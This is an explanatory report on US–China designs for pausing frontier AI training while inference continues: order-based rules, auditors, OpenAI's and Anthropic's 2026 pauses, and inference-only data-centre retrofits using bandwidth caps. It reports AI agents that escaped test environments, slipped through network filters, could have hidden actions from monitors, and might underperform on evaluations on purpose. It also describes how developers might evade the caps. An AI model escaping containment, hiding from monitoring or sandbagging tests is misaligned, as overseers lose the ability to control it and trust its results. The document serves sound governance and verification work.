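# Pausing AI training while inference continues: technical designs, verification and red lines between the United States and China

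## What would a pause on AI training stop, and what would keep running?

A pause on AI training is a rule under which developers stop making new, more capable AI models while data centres keep running existing ones. The rule depends on distinguishing two uses of the same chips, training and inference. Training computes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, from data or from scored trial and error. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs without changing its weights. When a person asks a chatbot a question, the chatbot answers through inference, using weights that its developer computed earlier in training.

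The proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Few companies can make them, because each model requires a very large number of specialised chips. Chips are also easier to count and inspect than software, which anyone can copy, so most designs for a pause focus on chips.

### How a model comes into being

A developer starts by collecting a very large amount of text, code and other data. Pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, turns this material into a model. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Training software compares the prediction with the real continuation, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across the whole collection. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or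 refuse dangerous requests.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. The developer may first train the model on worked examples of good answers. It often then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a programming task, the score may depend only on whether the code passes a set of tests.

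When the developer is satisfied with the model, it fixes the weights and copies them to the data centres that serve customers. From then on the model does only inference. A conversation with a user does not change the weights, although the developer may save the conversation and train a later model on it.

Training and inference overlap in reinforcement learning. The model produces its attempts by inference, and only the adjustment afterwards changes its weights. A company could in principle generate and score attempts during a pause, then adjust the weights after the pause ends.

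### Chips, pods and the size of a training run

*Building the Pause Button*, a guide by the campaign group PauseAI, uses OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 as its example of scale, with 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at $10,000 each, or $250 million for the chips alone. A model of that size does not fit on one chip, so operators spread each copy over a pod, a group of chips (often one rack) large enough to run it. A network called the interconnect carries data between the chips and between the pods.

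In pre-training, many copies of the model process different portions of the data in parallel. After each step they must combine their corrections to the weights, or they would become separate models. Every weight has its own correction, so the traffic between pods is enormous. In inference, the weights stay fixed and each copy answers its own users, so the copies have no corrections to combine. Several designs for a pause use this difference by capping the traffic between pods.

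The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible initial ceiling for a run and 10²⁰ FLOPS as a limit on cluster capacity, both as triggers for closer scrutiny. A cluster running continuously at 10²⁰ FLOPS would reach the ceiling in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

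One proposal is based on a limit on FLOP rather than tests for dangerous abilities, because a regulator can apply the limit before the model exists and because tests miss risks that nobody thought to test for. But better algorithms keep lowering the computing needed for a given level of ability, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. An expert panel would therefore revise the limit when a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing than its predecessors needed.

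### Three meanings of "pause"

People use the word for a halt, for a slowdown, and for the ability to halt later. The three would stop different things.

A halt would stop new frontier training. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a strict version in which companies could use their computing only for inference for outside customers and would have to leave any remainder idle. This would stop pre-training, post-training, the companies' own experiments and their internal use of models for research. It would also leave no computing for safety work. The group would like to make room for safety research, but such research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable.

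A halt based on a FLOP threshold is much narrower. It allows small training runs, and it may allow post-training of an existing model if that stays under the threshold. Post-training can add abilities as well as safeguards. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats restricting training, restricting post-training and restricting inference as separate capacities. Which of them a government needs depends on what models already exist when it acts.

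Under a slowdown, companies keep training but with less computing or weaker tools. One of AI Futures Project's options reserves at least 70% of a company's computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company must publish, which leaves at most 5% for improving its models. Another lets companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed a conditional slowdown in August 2026. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to shift computing and staff to inference, new applications or safety work. The institute calls the word "pacing" vague, with some justification, since it concedes that AI might still improve much faster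 under its own proposal than it does today.

The third meaning is a standing ability to halt, which governments would build now, without stopping anything, and use only if they needed it. It includes registers of chips, inspections of data centres, and hardware that limits what chips can do. The case for starting early is that much of the equipment does not exist yet. Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave each component what they call a preliminary grade for technical readiness. In their estimate, data-centre controls, such as limits on interconnect or switches that turn chips off, face no technological hurdles. Inference-only chips would take significant effort to develop, and monitoring built into the chips has no functional prototypes.

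### Calls for a pause, 2023 to 2026

The best-known call for a halt is Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March 2023 by a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter did not ask for a pause on inference. A few days later, Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) confirmed that the request did not extend to the use of systems already on the market.

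The letter gave no method for verifying the pause. It mentioned tracking large pools of computing only as one of the things policymakers should develop in the meantime. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the companies did not pause. The Guardian (2023) reported six months later that Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, had not expected it to stop them and blamed a "race to the bottom" that the executives were locked into.

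By 2025 some advocates had moved from calling for a halt to working out how one could function. Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a "Compute Pause Button" that would apply only to training above a threshold. It would combine limits in the hardware, tracking of chips from factory to user, and legal controls on who may make, sell or buy them. The paper draws largely on earlier proposals, and the researchers did not build or test any of the mechanisms. They say they do not assume that the necessary political will or technical maturity exists.

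In July 2026, employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that their employers could be close to automating AI research, that society "may need the option to buy time", and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for that option. An early copy has 1,171 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the Institute for Progress later counted over 1,300.

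The open letter from frontier lab employees calls for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this explained much of its support, because people could sign it without believing that the time to intervene had come. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. It appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company's system.

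In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) moved from preparing for a slowdown to advocating one, though he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He gave two reasons for a slowdown: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the escape at OpenAI showed what a more capable group of misaligned systems might do. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He considered today's models worth studying, and argued that spending "an extra year or two" on them could greatly reduce the risk.

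Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing down, rejects a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that it can be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replied that the argument about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause by one side only. He asked whether Amodei would favour a pause that included all relevant parties, and found no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes safe development is possible. Mowshowitz's first objection matters most for an agreement between the United States and China, because such an agreement is meant to remove the asymmetry that Amodei fears, though Amodei's other two reasons would still count against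 it.

### Why designers want to spare inference

The most obvious reason to let inference continue is financial. A pause would free the chips that had been training new models, and AI Futures Project observes that selling access to existing models is the clearest way for companies to earn money from those chips. A company that keeps its customers would lose less by complying, as would its investors and the government that taxes it.

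People and firms that have built their work around a model would suddenly lose access to it if the data centres shut down. The Institute for Progress says any near-term policy should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up. It considers a ban on new data centres a bad alternative because the ban would hold back research and also remove computing that could serve other purposes. Barnett and colleagues, who are much more worried about advanced AI, also say that the design of a halt must consider political viability and how to preserve AI's benefits.

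Allowing inference to continue makes a pause harder to verify. An inspector can confirm fairly easily that a chip has no power, but it is harder to establish that a busy chip is running inference for customers and not training a model. For this reason, AI Futures Project thinks that an international halt without preparation might require each country to temporarily shut down the large majority of its AI chips. Designs for inference-only data centres and chips are meant to avoid such a shutdown.

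### What continued inference leaves unsolved

A halt on training does not remove the abilities that existing models have. According to the Institute for Progress, research shows that available models can design functional viral genomes and outperform human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols. Someone who wants to misuse such a model needs only inference. The escape at OpenAI also involved models that were already running in a test environment, so a ban on new training runs would not by itself have prevented it. Barnett and colleagues conclude that once dangerous systems exist, governments have to restrict inference, and rules about training become much less relevant. A pause that lets inference continue therefore offers less protection the later it starts.

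The other gap is AI research done by AI. Existing models can write code, design experiments and look for better algorithms while they serve ordinary customers. How much this matters depends on how well they do it, and the evidence is mixed. The Institute for Progress cites a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. That result covers only one problem and two people, and it comes from the company that makes the models. The institute also notes that, as of August 2026, independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in general capabilities.

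Even a modest contribution could add up over a long halt. Researchers could stockpile better training methods and use them all at once when the halt ended. Those methods would also reduce the number of chips needed for a secret training run during the halt. AI Futures Project identifies further gaps in its 100% rule. Companies could produce training data ahead of time, and people would keep finding more efficient ways to run models, so the same chips could do more work. An outside firm could also buy inference, use it to generate the scored attempts that reinforcement learning needs, and sell them to the developer.

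To prevent this last trick, the group proposes forbidding companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data. For AI research done by AI, it suggests the age limit on models or, in the extreme case, a ban on using any AI for such research. Auditors would then have to decide whether what a model is doing counts as AI research, even though the same few lines of code may be used in a hospital's software or in the next frontier model. The group thinks such auditing "seems doable with some iteration", but it reports no trial.

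## Could a government halt training by order alone?

AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make American companies slow down today, "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". The government would issue an order, place auditors in the companies, protect employees who report violations, and punish companies that disobey. Nobody would need to modify chips or data centres. But the government would depend on what auditors and employees can see, and would need the legal power to give the order.

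### The four options

In August 2026 the group proposed four options, which it would introduce roughly in order of difficulty. The simplest is the 100% rule, which allows only outside inference. The group regards this rule as a stopgap until the government has rules that allow training to resume, and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away.

The second option sets the floors of 70% for outside inference and 25% for published safety research. The group would start the safety floor at about 5%, which is small enough to tolerate even if a company used all of it to make models more capable, and raise it once the research looked useful. The government would also test the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the floors based on their abilities. A company might make its models do badly on these tests, but the group expects auditors to detect this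 by training the models further on the tested tasks and by using AI to search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

As an alternative to the floors, the group proposes the nine-month age limit on models that assist AI research. A model finished in March 2027 could start helping in December. The company could sell it in the meantime, so the public would have it before the company's own researchers did. The delay would also postpone when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to its own aims. According to the group's modelling, AI would progress faster under this rule than under the floors while models are weaker, and more slowly once they are stronger.

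The effect depends on how much AI contributes to research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The age limit would remove only part of that gain, because researchers could still use older models.

The most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with an employee's access would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would hold each company to a limit. The group's example is 1% per company per month. If the risks are independent, three companies at that limit would reach a combined 40% after 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 0.40). The group thinks the United States might achieve that level of risk alone,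 compared with 75% at full speed. It acknowledges that the limit is enormously high compared with the one in a billion per flight hour that American regulators allow for catastrophic failure in aircraft.

The group considers a well-run risk ceiling the best of the four, because companies would gain from choosing safer methods and could move faster when they had strong evidence of safety. But a risk ceiling also relies most on judgement. A government that disliked a company could pressure the assessors, whereas a rule about shares of computing applies the same percentage to everyone.

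### One company's chips under each rule

AI Futures Project lists how companies divide their computing as one of the facts they could begin to disclose, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company has 100,000 identical chips. It uses 40,000 to serve customers and 60,000 for training, experiments and its own use of models. By cutting prices, it could sell the output of at most 56,000 chips.

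| Rule | Outside customers | Published safety research | Own research and training | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 0 |
| 100% outside inference | 56,000 | 0 | 0 | 44,000 |
| Floors of 70% and 25% | 56,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Nine-month age limit | 40,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 0 |

The third row assumes that the floors apply to the computing a company actually uses. Since 56,000 is 70% of 80,000, the company may run 80,000 chips and must switch off the other 20,000. Computing for its own research falls by 93%. If it had enough customers for 70,000 chips, it could run all 100,000 and keep 5,000 for its own research. A rival that already sold that much would have no idle chips and no need to cut prices, so the same percentages would affect the two companies very differently.

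In its own modelling, AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would also improve models' capabilities as much as an extra 5% of computing would. On that assumption, the company's 4,000 research chips would have the effect of 8,000. Under the age limit, the company would not have to move any chips. It could continue its largest training runs, but its researchers would have to work with older AI assistants.

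An order would also have to specify how to classify the computing used for monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing used to monitor its training and evaluation at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored, with large variations. If regulators counted monitoring as a company's own research, a company subject to the floors would have a reason to do less of it.

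### Ways around the rules

The AI Futures Project's proposed ban on buying AI-generated data is meant to stop a company from having another firm produce scored attempts for it during a halt. The group offers no specific remedy for attempts that the company stockpiled before the order took effect, but points out that the company still could not do frontier training during the halt. The stockpiled data would still be usable afterwards, so a government that wanted to prevent a sudden jump in capabilities would need to restrict the use of that data when training resumed.

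Customer logs raise a similar problem, because a company that serves more customers collects more conversations to learn from. The group's ban on training on customer data would cover any data the company keeps from outside inference. The ban matters immediately under the floors, but only after the halt ends under the 100% rule, which allows no training until then. In both cases auditors would have to trace where training data came from, which is a different job from counting the chips that serve customers.

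The two bans cover data but not ideas, so a start-up funded by the company could buy inference as an outside customer, use it for AI research and share what it learned with the company. A workable order would therefore need to define "outside customer" narrowly.

Distinguishing safety research from capabilities research is even harder. The group expects regulators to do it badly, because companies know more about their own work than regulators do and most research is a mixture of the two. It proposes requiring companies to publish the research they do with their safety allocation, instead of having regulators classify it. A company that used the allocation to improve its models would pay for all of the computing and share the results with its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published.

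Publication might discourage researchers from experimenting on the company's production code, because the code would leak, and their findings might then apply less well to the models in use. The group would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to approve further redactions, and the auditors, who would see the full records, would ensure that any advance in capabilities was still published. The group also describes an alternative in which safety research stays private, and auditors judge whether the work is genuine and estimate how much it would improve the company's models. That would protect secrets, but it would require the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

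The group has no rule against finding more efficient ways to run existing models. Under the floors, though, the government could at least measure the resulting progress and tighten the percentages.

### Auditors and whistleblowers

AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties are harsh enough, interviews with employees and legal protection for whistleblowers might suffice to verify how a company divides its computing. It would still prefer auditors who work inside the company with the access of a privileged employee. They could come from a government agency, certified private bodies like those that classify ships, or even rival companies. AI systems could do some of the reading, and because operators can shut an AI auditor down and wipe its memory, it could inspect secrets without retaining them.

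In preliminary grades from July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rate these tools less uniformly. They see no technological hurdles to whistleblower channels or mandatory reporting of capabilities, but judge that in-house auditors need significant effort before real use. They give automated auditors the lowest grade, meaning that no working prototype existed. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the grade is a reason to test automated auditors before a halt depends on them.

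Some outside scrutiny now exists. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, as UNN reported. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and the research organisation Redwood Research carried out a pilot review at OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review suggests that outsiders with access can find problems a company has missed. Auditors enforcing a halt would also need the right to return and verify any fixes.

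### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily stopped some training in 2026. After its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI first paused inference by frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

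The pause was partial. OpenAI said it did not halt all research, and smaller training runs continued. Work on products for customers also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). After the initial stop, the company reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

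A second pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The pause probably did not affect customers, because OpenAI's later statement refers to the return of "internal inference".

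According to that statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. The 11 days appear to be counted from 20 September, when the company stopped the first run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision on the wider pause to 25 September, so much of the work may have stopped for only about six days. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident and expected to need further pauses as AI develops.

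In November, Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026) and would make up some of the lost time. The company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its progress on security was unsatisfactory by January.

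Anthropic also introduced a small voluntary version of the age limit, and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. AI Futures Project's nine-month limit would be about 20 times as long as Anthropic's wait. An order that applied to every company would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting longer.

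These episodes are good evidence that a company can interrupt training and restart it within days or weeks while still serving customers. They are much weaker evidence about a compulsory halt, because the companies chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to resume, and the dates come from their own statements. None of the pauses lasted long enough to give a company much reason to look for ways around the pause.

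### Who could give the order?

No single comprehensive federal law governs the development or use of AI in the United States, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, calls for collaboration with the private sector. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the order created the basis for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. By October the administration had a framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called a de facto licensing system for AI models. The government had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered.

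A president can also pressure AI companies without an AI law. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the administration imposed export controls on a leading AI company earlier in 2026 with little or no justification. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on superintelligence, has said the administration would probably do so again to a company that did not cooperate. A company facing that threat might stop training when asked. But such pressure gives auditors no right of entry, and the government could apply it to one company and spare another. The Cato Institute also argues that the First Amendment protects expression involved in much AI development, so a company could possibly challenge a formal order in court on that ground.

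The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president broad powers to intervene in the economy. Presidents have used it to direct companies to supply the military and, during the Covid-19 pandemic, to have General Motors make ventilators. Pentagon leaders recently discussed using it as leverage over the chipmaker Nvidia, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, though a Pentagon official denied this. One administration official said the law could force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects. These examples all involve telling a company what to make, so an order not to train a model would be a different use of the law. AI Futures Project mentions the Act only as a possible way to control the supply of computing.

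Congress would have to grant the stronger powers. AI Futures Project believes the government could impose some of its options alone, but that an agency able to compel audits may require legislation. The Institute for Progress asks Congress for incident reporting and whistleblower protections, both of which enforcement by order would rely on. UA.News reports that Amodei wants federal law to require a risk assessment before each new training run, outside testing, and employee-level access for evaluators, and to let a regulator ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous.

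Regulators in Europe and China have their clearest powers over models that companies already offer to users. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that does not comply. The Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI allow regulators to order a provider to suspend its service, but do not cover organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Both sets of rules make it easier to stop a company from serving a model than from training one, whereas a pause that spares inference requires regulators to stop training while services continue.

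## How can an existing data centre be limited to inference?

In an inference-only retrofit, engineers would divide a data centre's chips into pods, keep the fast connections inside each pod, and slow the traffic between pods. The chips could still serve customers but could no longer train a large model together in a useful time. An order to stop training, by contrast, leaves the chips able to train and relies on people to notice if they do. None of the groups working on the retrofit has reported converting a working data centre. The evidence so far consists of calculations, a small experiment from July 2026 and early prototypes of some components.

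### From fixed sets to retrofits

In 2024 Kulp and colleagues proposed the "fixed set", a group of chips with fast connections to one another and only a slow connection to anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a design in which the manufacturer would authorise each chip to connect only with the others in its pod, and a tamper-resistant component called a hardware root of trust would confirm that the connections were genuine. Repairs would be difficult because chips and network equipment in large clusters fail regularly, and a pod with a fixed membership cannot easily accept a replacement. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets among the features that could make exported chips less useful to a prohibited buyer.

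Fixed sets would not help with chips already in use, so Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed limiting the network equipment around the chips instead. Engineers could add this equipment to an existing building, but inspectors would need physical access to check it. The change would also be easy to reverse, whether the parties agreed to resume training or one government decided to abandon the agreement. Scher and Thiergart rated the approach as highly feasible and estimated that it would take less than two years to develop.

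### The conversion, step by step

The parties would start by choosing the size of a pod. It must be large enough to hold the largest permitted model and run it efficiently, but any extra capacity makes it more useful for training. Scher and Thiergart chose 128 Nvidia H100 chips, the group size Meta used for most of the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from Lucid Computing, which sells this kind of verification technology, uses a single rack of 72 newer chips. Governments that also wanted to restrict inference on large models could choose pods too small to hold them, perhaps with only four chips.

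Engineers would then install a traffic-capping device on every path out of each pod. Finding all the paths takes some care because AI data centres have no single standard layout (Cankaya, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*). Some use separate networks for communication between chips, for storage and for outside traffic, while others combine them. If engineers capped the network between chips but overlooked storage, pods could exchange data through shared files. The edge of a rack is a convenient boundary, because longer links generally use optical fibre, while the copper connections inside a rack are much harder to monitor.

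The cap makes loading a model onto a pod slow. At the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. They propose a physical switch that would restore full speed occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. But pods could also exchange training updates during those periods, so an inspector would need to know what data was transferred. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) suggests first loading the weights onto a server that the verifier trusts. The server would confirm that the model is permitted before sending it to the pod.

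Loading a model requires fast traffic only into a pod, whereas pods that train together must also send their updates out. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that uses data diodes, which let data flow only one way. RAND intended the design to protect models and customer data, not to prevent training, but a diode on the loading channel would do both.

Finally, inspectors would have to make sure the pods had no other way to communicate. Lucid Computing proposes cameras, custom enclosures, random inspections and an initial check inside the servers for undeclared network devices, especially wireless ones. Scher and Thiergart would consider placing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because even a 500 Mb/s connection, about the speed of a 5G phone, could let a pod join a training run. They would also monitor the supply of network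 equipment, in case someone had altered an approved cable to carry more data than allowed.

The inspectors would only need to know how much data crosses the boundary and that data cannot leave any other way, so they could work without seeing the weights, the code or the customers' data.

### How much traffic each activity needs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin work through the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Each training step produces one correction, or gradient, per weight. At two bytes per gradient, the total is:

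671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.34 TB

Each pod sends this amount after every step and receives the same amount back. If a step takes ten seconds, the pod needs about 134 GB/s in each direction.

Inference only requires the pod to exchange text with the outside. A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Sarbakysh and Moskvin take 10,000 tokens per second per chip as a high figure for this model on current hardware, and allow two bytes per token. For a pod of 72 chips:

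72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 MB/s

Training therefore needs about 93,000 times as much traffic in each direction as inference. The step time and token rate are approximate, but even if the true ratio were ten times smaller, a cap could still be set well above what inference needs and well below what training needs.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart calculated a ratio of 1.5 million for Llama 3.1 405B, from 131 GB/s for training and 85 kB/s for inference. Much of the difference between this ratio and the newer one comes from faster inference, since their figures imply about 310 tokens per second per chip, one thirtieth of the newer rate. They suggested a cap of 1 megabit per second (125 kB/s). That was ample for the pod they had in mind, but less than a tenth of what a 72-chip pod would need at the rate assumed in 2026. An agreement would therefore need both an initial cap and a procedure for revising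 it.

### The July 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on real chips, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team published their work. Scher supervised the project, so it was not an independent test of his proposal. They rented two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and connected them with an ordinary Ethernet link. A small program on each server reported how much data passed between the two.

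They first trained two small language models across the nodes, including an 8-billion-weight version of Llama. Traffic averaged 2–3 GB/s in the main comparison. They then ran three finished models. Text inference averaged around 10 kB/s. Image generation, at one request every two seconds, peaked near 700 kB/s, while video generation produced less traffic because each clip took longer to compute. All three stayed below 1 MB/s once the models had loaded. Scher and Thiergart had worried that a cap might rule out images and video. These results make that less likely, at least for lightly used systems.

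Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that a hard cap of 1 MB/s would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. They also designed an alarm that would go off if traffic exceeded the same rate, or if more than 2 GB passed in an hour. The hourly total matters because the monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds and could miss short bursts, a weakness that a hard cap would not have.

The experiment, though very small in scale, confirms that the difference in traffic appears in practice. Commercial systems often spread one model over dozens of chips and use techniques that the experiment left out, such as storing intermediate results from earlier in a conversation. Moving those results between machines could add traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also did not test the experimental work that occupies many of a developer's chips. They ran the monitoring software on the same machines it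 monitored, which in a real inspection would belong to the company under suspicion. They call this version "trivially spoofable", since the operator could report false numbers.

### Training with less communication

A developer facing a cap could try to train with less traffic. DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets each copy of a model train alone for many steps before the copies combine their changes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this by having the two nodes train the 8-billion-weight Llama model and combine their changes every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. But the nodes exchanged almost nothing for long periods and then sent bursts of 150–200 MB/s, which the alarm easily detected.

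Detecting the run is easier than preventing it. Under a 1 MB/s cap, moving 10 TB between the nodes would take about 116 days, but moving 100 GB would take only 28 hours. A cap alone might therefore delay training a model this small only modestly. A larger model has more weights to exchange, so the same cap would slow it more.

Based on published results, Scher and Thiergart estimated that copies of Llama 3.1 405B could communicate 100 times less often during training, and that developers could compress each exchange by another factor of 100. Together these would reduce the traffic from 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s. They chose their cap of 125 kB/s to make even this kind of training about 100 times slower. They acknowledge that multiplying the two savings is imprecise, partly because the compression result came from adjusting an existing model rather than training one from scratch.

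Researchers disagree about how long such limits would remain useful. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect modest near-term benefits that progress in distributed training may quickly reduce. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more positive, and says that fixed sets directly block the communication that DiLoCo needs. Whether they do depends on the bandwidth cap. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a cap of 1 MB/s would slow a low-communication run of the Llama model about 13-fold, while a cap of 20 MB/s would not slow it at all.

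Developers could also split one large model across pods, with each pod handling some of its layers. The pods would exchange the intermediate results for each token instead of gradients for every weight. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 128 pods connected this way could train on only 12.5 tokens per second under their cap. Even if compression and other improvements made training 100 times faster, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama.

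### Lucid Computing's traffic-shaping design

Lucid Computing's design is meant to stop a developer from training a model ten times the size of today's largest. The company estimates that a current frontier model has 6 trillion weights, so the forbidden model would have 60 trillion. Each rack of 72 chips becomes a pod, with bandwidth capped at 1 Gbps (125 MB/s) in each direction. Pods cannot contact one another directly. They receive requests only through a router, which sends each request to a randomly chosen pod.

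The random routing is meant to stop developers from splitting a model across pods. In a split model, the pod that handles one group of layers has to send its results to the pod that handles the next group, and the router makes it unlikely that they arrive there. The company claims the cap and the router together would make training a 60-trillion-weight model at least 350 times slower, or require at least 350 times as many chips.

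The calculation behind that figure begins with memory. The company allows 8 bytes per weight for everything that training has to keep in memory, which comes to 480 TB. A pod has 30.5 TB of fast memory, so the model would have to be spread over 16 pods. For each token, intermediate results would have to cross the 15 boundaries between pods twice, once forwards and once backwards. Each crossing carries about 8 kB, assuming that the developer can compress the data to a quarter of its normal size. The total is:

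30 × 8,192 bytes ≈ 246 kB per token

Only one pod in 16 holds the right part of the model, so on average each result goes through the router 16 times before it reaches such a pod. This raises the traffic to about 3.9 MB per token. Without restrictions, a pod could process 12,000 tokens per second, which would require 47 GB/s. The cap allows 0.125 GB/s, about 375 times less.

At roughly that slowdown, 10,000 pods with 720,000 chips would take about four years to complete a training run that 440 unrestricted pods could finish in three months. The company estimates the cost at $50–100 billion.

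These numbers come from an AI research tool based on Anthropic's Claude, which the company asked to estimate a minimum. The analysis includes its formulas and makes many assumptions in the developer's favour, but the company had not built the system or let anyone try to defeat it. The minimum also depends on details that an operator might control. If the operator could choose which pods sit behind each router, it could group the pods that hold the same part of the model, and the slowdown could fall to about 25. The analysis therefore recommends that auditors assign pods to routers at random and change the assignments regularly.

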